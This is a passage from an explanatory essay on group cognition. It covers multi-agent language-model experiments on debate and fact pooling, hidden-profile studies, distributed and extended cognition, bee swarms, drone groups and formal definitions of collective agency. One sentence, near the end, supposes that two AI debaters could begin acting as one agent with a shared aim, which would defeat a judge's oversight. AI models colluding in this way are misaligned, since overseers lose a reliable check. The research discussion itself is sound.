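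He and colleagues prove that no method of selecting among the independent answers can beat T(n), even if the selector reads the agents' reasoning and knows how confident each one is. They conclude that a group that exceeds this limit must owe its extra correct answers to what its members exchanged. But an agent that revises its answer in a second round has also had more time to think, which might help it even if it ignored the others. Ruling this out would also require comparing the group with a single agent that uses the whole budget to think for longer.

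The first tests gave every agent the whole question. He and colleagues rebuilt three existing methods with agents based on a model of 9 billion parameters from Qwen, a family of language models:

- In debate, the agents exchange answers and reasons over several rounds.
- In a system called DeLM, they post messages on a shared board.
- In AOrchestra, a coordinator hands out parts of the task.

None of the three methods beat the equal-cost vote on any of the six benchmarks, which included graduate-level science questions, long documents, web research and software repairs. On the science questions, four larger agents, with 27 billion parameters each, scored 89.9% with two rounds of debate and 90.9% with a shared board, compared with a pass@n of about 95%. Neither method reliably beat one agent working alone.

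This is because every agent already had the question and the evidence, so messages mostly repeated what their readers knew. Messages can also do harm. In one discussion that the paper reproduces, the majority overruled the only agent with the right answer.

Choi, Zhu and Li reached a similar conclusion in *Debate or Vote* (2025). They found that majority voting accounted for most of the improvement usually credited to debate on seven benchmarks. They also analysed a simplified mathematical model in which debate leaves an agent's expected confidence in the right answer unchanged. In this model, debate is as likely to talk an agent out of a right answer as into one, so it can improve on a vote only if something makes agents more likely to correct errors than to adopt them.

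### When the facts are split

He and colleagues got very different results when each agent had only some of the facts. They used HiddenBench, a set of 65 decisions designed so that the facts known to everyone point to the wrong option.

In such a task, four officials might have to choose between a school and a sports hall as an emergency shelter. All of them know that the school is nearer and has more beds. One also knows that the road to the school is flooded, another that the school has no power, a third that the hall has a generator, and the fourth that the road to the hall is clear. Each official might well choose the school based on what she knows. A vote would then be unanimous and wrong, and pass@n would be zero. If they pool their facts, the hall is the obvious choice.

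Four agents based on the 27-billion-parameter model worked on these tasks under different rules about what to exchange:

| What the agents exchanged | Accuracy | Pass@n at equal cost | Cost in independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages on a shared board | 37% | 70% | 8.6 |
| Answers and reasons, two rounds | 69% | 70% | 8.8 |
| Answers and reasons, three rounds, with a hint that the facts were split | 84% | 73% | 11.1 |
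| Messages with everyone's facts attached | 88% | 69% | 7.9 |
| Only their own private facts | 96% | 65% | 6.2 |

The agents that forwarded only facts did best, at the lowest cost in the table. They exceeded pass@n by 31 percentage points, so they correctly answered many questions on which every independent answer was wrong. Forwarding facts also beat pass@n with the 9-billion-parameter model and with a 35-billion-parameter model.

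Debate did worse because agents passed on conclusions they had drawn from partial facts, and other agents adopted those conclusions without learning the facts behind them. In one record, an agent that could see every fact still followed a misleading argument that another agent had attached to them.

These results depend heavily on how the researchers chose the tasks. Each independent agent in the comparison held only one member's share of the facts, and the shared facts pointed to a wrong answer, so these agents were bound to struggle. HiddenBench therefore measures how well a group pools its facts, which is narrower than intelligence. He and colleagues built a second benchmark, SplitBench, from 1,500 tasks written by one of the language models they tested, keeping the 697 that members could solve only by pooling their facts.

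A single agent with all the facts and the same budget as the group scored 94%, compared with 96% for the group that forwarded facts. So someone who can give all the information to one agent has little reason to divide it among four. The group's advantage matters when information arrives in separate places, as it does for drones on opposite sides of a hill.

The budget also counts only the tokens that agents write. Reading other agents' messages takes time and computing power too, so leaving it out favours groups whose members read a lot. Including it would probably narrow the gap between the group and its independent competitors, particularly in larger groups where everyone reads everything.

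The preprint contains good evidence that a group can improve without its members improving much on their own. The researchers trained the 9-billion-parameter agents on turns from their own discussions that had passed an automatic check, and repeated this for five generations. On a set of 200 tasks in which the facts were split among the agents, the group's accuracy rose from 51% to 89%, while the computation it used fell from the equivalent of 13.9 independent agents to 7.9. An agent working alone stayed below 18% throughout. The trained agents became better at pooling facts but still needed each other to solve the tasks. The 89% is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same 200 tasks to choose which candidates to keep, and the reference answers came from the untrained model when it saw every fact.

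### Why people overlook what one member knows

Psychologists studied groups whose members hold different information long before computer scientists did. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When each member saw only some of the best candidate's strengths, fewer than a quarter of the groups chose that candidate, although the members still had all the information between them. In *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012), Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 such studies and found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups in which every member had all of it.

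Part of the reason is that a fact known to more members has more chances to be mentioned. Suppose each member of a group of four independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows. A fact that only one member knows comes up 30% of the time. A fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), because it is missed only if all four fail to mention it. The gap widens as the group grows. In a group of ten, the shared fact comes up 97% of the time and the private one still only 30%.

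Members also tend to form a preference before the discussion starts, and in these experiments the facts they start with favour the wrong option. If they begin by saying which option they prefer, they may find that they agree and end the discussion. When a member raises a private fact, nobody else can confirm it, whereas a member who mentions a familiar fact gets agreement and seems well informed. The silent groups in the piano-movers' puzzle had a related problem, since their members gave up their own ideas in favour of the ones they expected others to have.

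Even if one member announces the right answer, the others may not recognise it. *The more the merrier* tested this with two problems that fewer than one person in five could solve: a version of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for a short route through a set of points, and a geometric puzzle. When people who had failed a problem were shown a correct solution, 88% accepted it for the route problem but only 36% for the geometric puzzle. A group could therefore come close to pass@n on the route problem, because one member who solves it can convince the rest, but on the geometric puzzle that member would probably be outvoted.

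Language-model agents, too, often fail to share their private facts unless their instructions require it. Fact forwarding works because it takes away the choice of what to mention. A committee could do much the same by having each member write down what she knows before anyone states a preference.

### What makes interaction worth its cost

In these studies, groups gained most from interaction when their members had different information and made different errors, and when the benefits of communicating outweighed the drawbacks.

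Information can be split among agents even when none of it is hidden. In DocSweep, one of He and colleagues' tests, every agent could open every document, but no single agent could read them all. Four agents that organised themselves opened many of the same documents and scored 20%. When the researchers assigned three agents to read different documents and a fourth to combine their findings, the score rose to 93%, compared with a pass@n of 17%. Most of the benefit came from the sensible division of labour that the researchers had imposed.

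Differing errors matter in groups that interact as well as in groups that average or vote. In a large team of ants carrying a load, one ant's bad pull makes little difference as long as the others pull in different wrong directions or follow the load. If they all make the same mistake, the persistence that moves the load along a wall will keep it stuck in a dead end. Identical copies of a language model have the same problem whenever they see the same evidence, and discussion tends to make it worse by persuading the minority to adopt the majority's view.

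How much communication hinders a group depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of multi-agent system in 180 configurations, giving each the same token budget. On financial analysis, which agents can divide into separate parts, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent. The teams spent tokens on messages that they could otherwise have used to work out the plan. Teams also tended to bring little or no benefit once a single agent succeeded about 45% of the time, just as the ants gained little from being in a group when the maze was easy.

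Agents without a central coordinator can use many tokens organising themselves. In a further HiddenBench experiment, He and colleagues allowed each of four agents to read only one message, but let it give this right to another agent. In about a third of the runs, one agent collected enough reading rights to see every fact, becoming a hub without being assigned the role. Allowing such transfers raised accuracy from 50% to 68%, but the group used as many tokens as 21 independent agents, and about two thirds of those tokens were used for negotiating and waiting. A group whose designer had appointed the hub in advance scored 86% using about half as many tokens. Of the six models tested, only one formed hubs regularly, another did so in fewer than 5% of runs, and four never did.

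## Whether a swarm is one cognitive system

A team of ants can carry a load in a steady direction that no single ant keeps track of, and four agents can reach a decision that none of them has enough information to make alone. Some researchers conclude that the group itself remembers and decides. This idea is easier to judge in a group of people working with instruments, because an observer can watch the information move between them.

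### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins studied how an airliner's crew keep track of the speeds they need for landing. A wing designed for fast flight gives too little lift at low speed, so pilots extend panels called slats and flaps as they slow down. Each slat and flap setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight. If the crew slow down too much before extending the panels, the wing may stall, causing the aircraft to lose height.

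The crew of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80 had a booklet of speed cards for different aircraft weights, usually in steps of 2,000 pounds. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, one pilot flew while the other read the aircraft's weight from a gauge. If the gauge showed 121,600 pounds, the second pilot opened the booklet at the card for 122,000 and put it where both could see it. The card gave a minimum speed of 227 knots with the flaps and slats retracted, 177 with only the slats extended, and so on down to a landing speed of 128. He read the speeds aloud, and each pilot set four pointers, called speed bugs, to match them on the rim of his own airspeed dial.

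Ten to fifteen minutes later, the aircraft began to slow. When the needle came near a bug, the pilot flying called for the next setting and the other moved the lever. Neither had to recall the number 227. On the final approach, an orange pointer marked the target speed. Its base was about ten knots wide, so if the needle pointed at any part of it, the aircraft was within five knots of the target. The engineers had wanted a pointer that was easy to find but never hid more than one large mark on the scale, and had not planned this use.

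Hutchins argues that the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds, because pilots and instruments together create a representation of them, keep it, and later use it to guide what they do. The same speeds are on the card, on two dials and perhaps in both pilots' memories, so the pilots can catch a mistake by comparing the copies. Hutchins denies that the bugs improve the pilots' own memories. With the bugs in place, a pilot only has to see whether a needle is close to a pointer, instead of remembering a number and comparing it with another.

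This is an example of distributed cognition, the view that several people, animals or devices can share the work of remembering, inferring and deciding. The view is useful to researchers because they can see the card and the bugs but cannot look inside a pilot's head. Hutchins had observed more than a hundred flights, but his account is simplified and based on an airline's manual rather than a record of particular landings. A later paper, *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, calls his approach an advance on studying pilots one at a time, but argues that it still falls short of describing the joint system.

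### Extended minds

Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a different claim in *The Extended Mind* (1998), that a person's mind can include objects outside the body. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, while a woman named Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was at that address before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it. They conclude that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it plays the same role in his life as memory does in Inga's.

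An extended mind is one person's mind with an added part, whereas distributed cognition need not belong to any one person. Each pilot sets his own speed bugs and checks the other's, so the bugs do not become part of either pilot's mind. In *Collaboration, Exploitation, and Distributed Animal Cognition*, Theiner describes extended cognition as exploitative and distributed cognition as collaborative, but he also examines animal cases in which the distinction is less clear. An ant on a pheromone trail could be an example, since she uses the trail much as Otto uses his notebook but shares it with the rest of the colony.

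If one drone in a swarm stores its data on a computer on the ground, at most that drone has an extended memory. The swarm has a better claim to a memory of its own if all the drones read and update a shared map that determines where they search next.

### The argument for swarms

The case for treating a swarm as a cognitive system has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A process is cognitive if it gathers, stores and transforms information to guide flexible behaviour.
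2. Some swarms do this as wholes.
3. Those swarms are therefore cognitive systems.

House-hunting bees show how a swarm can process information as a group. Scouts gather information about sites, and the swarm stores it in the number of scouts committed to each site, even as individual bees stop dancing and others start. Recruitment and stop signals then turn these numbers into a choice that guides the whole swarm.

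Theiner, Allen and Goldstone (2010), in *Recognizing group cognition*, support the argument by taking one ability at a time, such as memory or problem solving, and asking whether the concepts psychologists apply to individuals also fit groups. This approach doesn't rely on a general definition of cognition. A memory system, on their account, stores information from experience, makes it available later, and uses it to deal better with similar situations. This description doesn't require the system to be inside one person's head. They add that anyone who rules out group cognition in advance has to explain why cognition should occur at only one level of organisation.

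They also adapt a principle from Clark and Chalmers. When a group facing a task goes through a process that people would call cognitive in someone's head, the group is performing that cognitive process. One of their examples is a lawn between university buildings. People prefer short routes but also ground that others have already walked on. Under the right conditions, their footsteps produce a network of paths that connects the buildings with close to the smallest total length. Finding such a network is a hard mathematical problem, and none of the walkers is trying to solve it.

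The philosopher Bryce Huebner also defends group minds, but he sets a much higher standard. According to Tollefsen's review of his book *Macrocognition* (2014), Huebner requires a group to contain specialised subsystems, each handling its own task. These must exchange messages that build more complex representations than any of them produces alone. He thinks few groups qualify, although crime scene investigation teams come close and large physics collaborations might.

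Huebner rules out a group mind in three situations: when an organisation merely carries out the aims of a few powerful people, when a group's behaviour arises from simple rules its members follow, and when a group only aggregates its members' judgements. He excludes termite colonies for the second reason, but he calls a honeybee colony a minimal mind, with representations that are closely tied to its immediate surroundings and fall short of beliefs.

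Models of house-hunting bees also use simple rules, so it is not obvious why bees meet Huebner's standard and termites do not. The difference may be that scouts report on distant sites and the swarm weighs the reports before it acts, while a termite responds to the piece of wall in front of it. Huebner's standard gives little support to counting a classic robot swarm as one cognitive system. Şahin asked for large groups of identical robots with local rules, and such a group has no specialised subsystems. A group in which some drones map the ground, others identify objects and others relay messages would come closer to meeting the standard.

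### Being connected to a cognitive process

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argue that being connected to a cognitive process does not make something part of it. Thinking soon stops if the heart stops supplying the brain with blood, but the heart does not think. In the same way, Otto's notebook may affect his thinking without belonging to his mind. Adams and Aizawa also object to calling every process that contributes to intelligent behaviour cognitive, because that only gives the process a new label and would cover many chemical reactions in the brain.

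The example of the heart need not refute the premise about cognition, because the heart delivers oxygen and does not store or transform information about the task. Simple machines are a harder case. A thermostat that learns when a family comes home measures the temperature, stores information and adjusts the heating. Anyone who accepts the premise must either call this thermostat a very simple cognitive system or say how much flexibility cognition requires.

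Theiner and his co-authors say that their account of groups avoids the charge of confusing connection with membership, and there is good reason to think it does, at least in part. The claim about Otto adds an object to a mind that a person already has. Scout bees, however, are already parts of the swarm, whether or not it is cognitive. The charge still applies to things outside the members, such as a pheromone trail, a shared map or a computer on the ground. Anyone who counts one of these as part of the cognitive system has to show that it does some of the remembering or deciding and does not merely affect it.

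Adams and Aizawa also require cognition to involve representations whose meaning does not depend on convention. The bug at 227 stands for a speed only because people printed a scale on the dial and agreed how to use it. A symbol for "safe corridor" on a drone's map also depends on convention, since a programmer chose it. A waggle dance fits this condition better, because nobody assigned it a meaning, yet it directs bees to a particular place and can direct them to the wrong one.

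### Whether the group explains anything

The philosopher Robert Rupert has argued for about two decades that a process is cognitive because it belongs to a stable set of mechanisms that work together on many different tasks. His *Extended cognition and the priority of cognitive systems* (2012) maintains that comparing a process with what happens in a head is not enough to distinguish cognition from everything else. On Rupert's view, a traveller who glances at a station clock does not form a new cognitive system with it, because the traveller's brain exists before and after the glance and works with thousands of other objects.

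Bee colonies meet this condition surprisingly well. A colony can outlive its workers by years, and it uses the same mechanisms for different jobs. Bees dance to advertise both food and nest sites, and they give the stop signal in both settings. A robot swarm that can only sort itself into two groups would have a weaker claim, even if it did so reliably for a decade.

Rupert's other objection is that group minds are superfluous. In *Against Group Cognitive States*, he asks whether Microsoft can literally intend to develop a new operating system, as English speakers readily say. Executives intend to have the system built, managers assign the work and programmers write the code. If these people's intentions explain everything the company does, a further intention in the company itself adds nothing to the explanation. Since it is better not to assume more minds than an explanation needs, Rupert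 concludes that there are strong reasons to doubt group minds. *Group Cognition & Explanatory Simplicity* (2012), a dissertation on his arguments, notes that he still leaves open whether they might be discovered.

The objection seems to prove too much, because neurons might make a person's mind superfluous in the same way. But an explanation that mentions only Microsoft's employees is already psychological, because employees have intentions, while one that mentions only neurons leaves psychology out. The argument is therefore strongest against groups of people. A drone has no rich mental life that could make the group's superfluous, though its program may make it so. If the program, the messages and the terrain account for every turn, describing what the swarm remembers might seem to add nothing.

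In *Group minds and explanatory simplicity*, Sprevak and Statham (2015) examined three ways of measuring simplicity and found that explanations in terms of individuals were not simpler on any of them. Counting minds is only one way to measure how much an explanation assumes. To explain why a bee swarm chose the left-hand box, one could list hundreds of dances, visits and head-butts, or say that support for the left-hand box reached the quorum first. The shorter explanation also covers swarms in which different bees met.

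In *The Multiple Interactive Levels of Cognition (MILCS) perspective on group cognition*, Goldstone and Theiner (2017) describe mechanisms that can operate at several levels. In one, competing options inhibit each other until the most attractive wins. If the same mechanism explains choices by a brain and by a group, it is useful to have one term for both. They also argue that clever people can be the interacting parts of a clever group, so having clever members doesn't leave the group with nothing to do.

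This reply shows that group-level explanations can be useful, but not that they must refer to a mind. "Support reached the quorum" describes the whole swarm without attributing a mind to it, as does "the cluster weighs two kilograms". A supporter of swarm cognition has to add that the number of committed scouts represents how good a site is, and a sceptic can accept the number but deny that it represents the site's quality. Rupert (2011), in *Empirical Arguments for Group Minds*, concedes that much depends on finding a mark that distinguishes cognition from other processes, and his survey of the proposed marks is inconclusive.

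### Whose cognition it is

Even if a group's work is cognitive, the cognition may belong only to its members. Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, compares solving a problem together with lifting a piano. Four people can lift a piano that none of them could lift alone, but they are still the only agents involved. Likewise, when a group solves a puzzle that none of its members could solve alone, each member contributes to the solution and there is no additional thinker.

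Ludwig illustrates this with a problem that takes three lifetimes to solve. One person works on it until she dies, another continues from her notes, and a third finishes it. They solved it together, but the group never existed at one time, and all the thinking at any moment took place in one person's head.

He also thinks that comparing a group with a head does not help. If the comparison covers only the problem that goes in and the answer that comes out, it leaves out how the answer was reached, and almost nobody accepts that as a theory of intelligence. If it covers the process in between, imagining that process inside a head helps only if we already know it is cognitive. The network of paths fails as an example of group cognition because nobody on the lawn was trying to minimise the length of the paths, and whatever network had appeared, someone could have thought of a goal that it met.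 If university planners had deliberately adjusted how visible the tracks were and how fast the grass grew back, the planners would have solved the problem by using the walkers.

Ludwig's answer is convincing where the members hold all the information. In a team that assembles a radio, for example, one person remembers the wiring, another remembers the casing, and each knows whom to ask. Ludwig says that the information is in individual memories and that individuals retrieve it. This answer does not work for a pheromone trail, or for the direction of a load that dozens of ants are pulling, because no ant holds that information. Epstein (2022), in *Why group mental states are not exhaustively determined by member states*, argues that even for groups of people, an account based only on members' attitudes is usually inadequate.

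Ludwig could answer that a trail carries information without representing anything, just as tree rings carry information about a tree's age. He holds that something counts as a representation only if it can be wrong, and that a system solves a problem only if it represents the problem as its own and means to solve it. By that standard, no insect colony or existing drone swarm has a good claim to solve problems. But the standard is demanding. Psychologists attribute memory to animals without first showing that they form such intentions, and Hutchins could describe the cockpit's memory without mentioning any goal beyond the crew's.

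So the argument for swarms succeeds if "cognitive" describes how a system handles information, and Ludwig's objection then does little to weaken it. The argument doesn't show that a swarm is a thinker in the way a person is. Ludwig calls the weaker conclusion trivial, but it matters to an engineer because it gives her a reason to look for memory in the marks and messages as well as inside each robot.

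### Four cases

The premises are vague enough that it helps to try them on cases where the answer is not obvious.

After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, traders sold shares in four companies that had helped to build and launch it. Three of the share prices steadied during the day, but Morton Thiokol's kept falling. The journalist James Surowiecki took this to mean that the market had judged Thiokol responsible. Huebner disagrees, arguing that the traders' own judgements explain the fall. The price combined and stored information from many people, and traders reacted to it, so the market was more than a collection of separate opinions. But the traders and companies were the ones who acted on that information, and it is hard to name anything that the market as a whole did with it. The market therefore meets the condition about storing and transforming information more easily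 than the one about guiding behaviour.

A traffic jam is not a cognitive system, even though it has a history and persists while its interacting members come and go. A jam can start when a driver brakes and the driver behind brakes a little harder, and soon cars are standing still. The jam creeps backwards along the road and can last long after the first car has left it. It preserves a trace of the first driver's braking, but no process uses that trace to adjust what the jam does. If the road ahead clears, the jam dissolves because individual drivers move off.

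Of the four, **a honeybee swarm** has the best claim to being one cognitive system, because it combines what its scouts find, adjusts its choice accordingly and acts as one body. The colony also uses the same mechanisms to find food, which helps to meet Rupert's demand for an integrated system. Ludwig would still say that the swarm only behaves as if it were solving a problem.

**A drone group on one mission.** Suppose six drones from different units search a valley together for half an hour and never fly together again. They keep a shared map of the areas they have searched, and redraw their sectors when one has to land. The argument for swarms counts them as a cognitive system because they gather, store and transform information and use it to adjust their search. Without the shared map and the changes to their sectors, they would be six machines working in parallel, and the argument would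 not apply.

Rupert's demand for a lasting system is harder for the drones to meet. Half an hour is short, but the bugs on an airspeed dial also hold their settings for only about that long. The cockpit has a more durable part, the booklet of cards, which stays valid for the life of the aircraft, and its pilots share training and procedures. The drones' counterpart is the software they all run. That software lasts, but it is not the group, and another six drones could run it tomorrow. If each mission began with the map from the previous one, there would be more reason to speak of one continuing system whose members change, as there is with bees.

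### The operator and the ground station

A person usually gives a drone group its task, and a computer on the ground often stores its map or divides up the area. Whether the person and the computer are part of the cognitive system depends on where one draws its boundary.

In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), his book on ship navigation, Hutchins proposed drawing the boundary of a cognitive system where the exchange of information drops sharply. By this test, the ship's crew and many of their instruments can form one system. The cockpit study fits the same pattern. Information about the speeds passes repeatedly among the two pilots, the card and the dials, but Hutchins treats air traffic control's instructions about how fast to fly as coming from outside.

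An operator could be in either position. If she only marks targets on a screen, as in the Hawaii exercise with Auterion's software, she resembles air traffic control. If she has to identify every object the drones find, and her answers determine where they look next, she is more like the pilot who reads out the speeds. The same goes for the ground station. The search can continue without it if it only records the video, but if it holds the only copy of the map, the group loses its memory when the link fails.

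A useful way to decide whether a component is part of the cognitive system is to ask whether it stores or transforms information that the group needs for a particular task. Counting messages is not enough, because a stream of video may go to a screen that nobody watches, and a single word can end the mission. Switching off a component to see what stops is not enough either, because a flat battery stops everything even though the battery only supplies power. The answer can differ between tasks. If the drones avoid collisions entirely by themselves, the system for that task contains only drones, but the system that identifies a missing walker includes the operator and her screen.

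If the operator is part of the cognitive system, some of the intelligence credited to the swarm is hers. A test that compares the group with separate drones must give both the same amount of her attention. When something goes wrong, an investigator should examine her display and workload as well as the software, just as an investigator of a wrongly set airspeed would examine the cockpit's speed card and what the pilots said to each other. If she directs the whole group, the system is no longer a swarm in the strict sense, although it may still be a good example of distributed cognition.

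Huebner would also deny that such a group has a mind of its own if it only carries out her aims. In another review of *Macrocognition*, Wringe explains that Huebner says this even of the Manhattan Project, because he believes its organisation served J. Robert Oppenheimer's goals. Wringe objects that people who had to deal with one of the project's laboratories might still have had good reason to treat it as a single agent. Similarly, someone who sees six drones approaching may have good reason to expect them to act together without knowing whose aims they serve.

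If the operator is outside the system, the drones have to remember and decide for themselves, and they should be able to continue when the link to her fails. Her role is then closer to that of Ludwig's planners, who set the conditions and let the walkers make the paths. She is still just as responsible for the result, and she can still have authority over the drones. Air traffic control, for example, can tell a crew to slow down even though it is outside the cockpit's memory for speeds, while the pilot who reads out the card is part of that memory and may be the junior officer on board.

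## Tests for whether a swarm thinks

A swarm can store and use information, as a cockpit does, without having beliefs or experiences of its own. People who ask whether a swarm thinks usually also want to know whether it has these. Philosophers designed most of the tests for single machines or for organisations such as courts and companies, so those tests need some adjusting for swarms.

### Judging by behaviour

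In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine does well if interrogators often guess wrong. The test measures how closely the machine's behaviour resembles a person's but does not measure how the machine produces that behaviour.

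A group of software agents could take the test as it stands by writing its replies jointly. Drones and bees would need a version without words. Observers might watch twelve drones, shown as dots on a screen, searching for a missing walker, and guess whether the drones are coordinating among themselves or one person is steering them all.

Drones could pass this version by replaying the flight paths from a search that a person had steered, and they would fool the observers until the walker turned up somewhere new. The philosopher Ned Block made a similar point about conversation. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything anyone could type during an hour-long conversation and looks each one up. Such a machine would pass without working anything out, though nobody could build a memory that large.

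A swarm of language-model agents can pass the test more easily, because a single language model converses fluently enough to write all the replies while the other agents do nothing. To learn anything about the group, the interrogator would also have to question agents individually and ask questions for which each agent has only some of the facts.

The test is also unfair to anything that thinks differently from people. Honeybees, for example, would fail because they cannot type. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, imagines visitors from a planet around the star Antares who look like woolly mammoths. They are excellent conversationalists who love Shakespeare, but they think about ten times more slowly than people. An interrogator could easily identify them by timing their replies, but it would be absurd to conclude that they cannot think.

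### Predicting a group from its beliefs and goals

You can usually predict a chess program's next move more quickly by assuming that it wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose a good move than by reading its code. Daniel Dennett calls this strategy the intentional stance, and in his 1987 book of that name he holds that anything whose behaviour it reliably predicts really has beliefs and goals. For a swarm, the test is whether ascribing beliefs and goals to the whole predicts its behaviour better than tracking its members.

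When a hundred drones each photograph their own square of a map, an observer who assumes that the group wants a complete map will predict the outcome correctly if every drone works. But if one drone crashes, she will expect another to cover its square, and none will. Tracking the drones separately would let her correctly predict that the map will be missing that square.

A honeybee swarm does much better. Someone who assumes that it wants a roomy cavity high above the ground can predict that it will choose one good site over four mediocre ones, without following a single bee. She can also expect it to succeed if an experimenter removes some of the scouts. But if the swarm finds two identical boxes, she can't tell from its goal which one it will choose, whereas someone who had counted the dancers could make a good guess. An observer who tracked every bee perfectly would always predict at least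 as well as one who considered only the swarm's goal, but the intentional stance takes far less work.

The same test can be applied to He and colleagues' language-model agents, which each held some of the facts about a decision. Suppose an observer assumes that the group reasons as one agent that knows everything its members know, and predicts that it will choose the option those facts support. She would nearly always be right when the agents forwarded their private facts, but wrong more than half the time when they posted messages on a shared board. So groups of the same kind of agent can pass or fail the test depending on what their members exchange.

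Very simple things can pass Dennett's test. A thermostat behaves as if it wanted the room at 20 degrees and believed the room was colder, and Dennett accepts that it has beliefs of a minimal sort. A group with real goals can fail the test if the observer is wrong about what those goals are.

### Formal definitions of a collective agent

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, turned this way of judging groups into mathematics. They describe a system with two models. The detailed model contains every member, while the simple one treats the group as a single decision-maker. The simple model is valid if it satisfies

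```
P_detailed( τ(V) after change y )  =  P_simple( V* after change ω(y) )
```

V is the set of variables in the detailed model, and V* is the smaller set in the simple model. τ (tau) translates V into V*, and ω (omega) translates any change an experimenter makes to the detailed model, such as altering the members' preferences, into a change to the simple one. P is the probabilities of the possible outcomes. The two models must therefore agree whether or not the experimenter makes a change. The group is a collective agent if, in the simple model, it also responds to every situation in the way that best serves some goal.

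Their simplest example is a learning program with two parts. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. Suppose the program runs a cleaning robot whose reward is the dust it collects. Neither part has the goal of collecting dust, because the critic is only trying to make accurate predictions and the actor is only trying to get high ones. But if someone moves the dust from the kitchen to the hall, the critic's predictions change and the actor sends the robot to the hall. Together, the two parts behave like one agent whose goal is to collect dust. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the simple model is valid for this kind of program when it makes a single decision.

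Unless a definition like this restricts the goals, almost anything counts as an agent. Even a stone acts perfectly rationally if it has no preference about where it lies. So they call an agent non-trivial only if the way it chooses changes when certain other parts of the system change. They then prove that a group whose members' rules stay the same whatever happens elsewhere is not a non-trivial agent, provided that the simple model is valid and includes all the information the group acts on.

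This definition excludes the hundred drones, whose flight plans are fixed. It also seems to exclude bees, at least during a single move. A scout responds to the cavity she finds, but her standards are largely inborn. If small cavities became safer than large ones, the swarm would keep choosing large ones, perhaps until evolution changed its preferences. A biologist who finds it useful to say that the swarm wants a roomy nest might reasonably consider the definition too strict.

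The team also simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens. Each citizen had preferences about pollution, and each country had a procedure for deciding how much to produce. After changing the citizens' preferences, the researchers tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. They compared their errors with those of a forecast that nothing would change:

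| How each country decided | Change in prediction error |
|---|---|
| It chose the level with the greatest total benefit, using payments to make citizens report their preferences honestly | 95% lower |
| It chose the median of its citizens' votes | 89% lower |
| A randomly chosen citizen decided | 9% higher |

The third procedure did badly at least partly because it put a new, randomly chosen citizen in charge each time. Under each one, the country was as single-minded as any person, so a poor score does not always mean that a group lacks unity. The good scores are also less impressive than they look, because the researchers were still tracking the members: the program that estimated each country's preferences received the change in every citizen's preferences.

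Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying their definition to language-model agents but have not done so. It could help check debates in which two models are supposed to argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. If the two had begun to act as one agent with a shared aim, the judge could no longer rely on the debate.

*A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency* (2025) bases group agency on the social ties that hold a group together. The group must be directed towards a collective goal but doesn't have to be aware of it. This suits swarms, whose members may not know what the swarm is achieving. A researcher would still have to decide which connections between drones or bees count as social ties.

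### Three drones and a landing site

A group agent is a group that has beliefs and goals of its own and acts on them with reasonable consistency. According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), the philosopher Christian List defines an agent as something with states that represent how things are and how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Philip Pettit add that a group agent must keep its judgements largely consistent, since it can't act sensibly on contradictory ones. Their test is for this consistency, which a group can lack even if every member has it.

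Suppose three drones have to decide whether to land together at a site. They all use the same rule, which is to land if the site is both flat and dry, and otherwise not to land. Each has seen the site from a different angle.

| | Is it flat? | Is it dry? | Should we land? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drone B | Yes | No | No |
| Drone C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

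Each drone's judgments are consistent, but most drones classify the site as flat, most classify it as dry, and most vote against landing. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

Other voting rules run into similar trouble. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of consistent opinions that the members might hold.
- It counts all members equally.
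- It settles each question from the votes on that question alone, in the same way for all questions.
- It always gives a complete and consistent set of answers.

The usual remedy is to stop requiring the group's answer to every question to match the majority vote on it. The drones vote only on whether the site is flat and whether it is dry, and a program uses the results to decide whether to land. Two of the three drones, B and C, think the group shouldn't land, but they have different reasons and neither reason has a majority, so the group lands. Alternatively, the drones could vote only on landing and stay in the air. That is also consistent, but the group would have no view about what was wrong with the site and wouldn't know whether to look for a flatter or drier one.

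The choice between these procedures affects safety. Suppose each drone is right about each feature 80% of the time and all their errors are independent:

| The site is really | Chance of landing if they vote on the features | Chance of landing if they vote only on landing |
|---|---|---|
| Flat and dry | 80% | 70% |
| Flat but wet | 9% | 7% |

Voting on the features finds more of the good sites but also leads to a few more bad landings, so the better procedure depends on how serious a crash would be.

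List and Pettit argue that a group which decides in this way has a mind of its own, in the sense that nobody can work out its view on a question just from its members' views on that question. They don't suppose that any extra force is at work. In *Group agency and social ontology*, List says that good social science often has to ascribe beliefs and goals to groups, but that group agency still has "individualistic" foundations. A sceptic can reply that three sets of votes and a line of code fully explain the landing. I would concede this example, since the code would do the same with three moisture gauges and three spirit levels.

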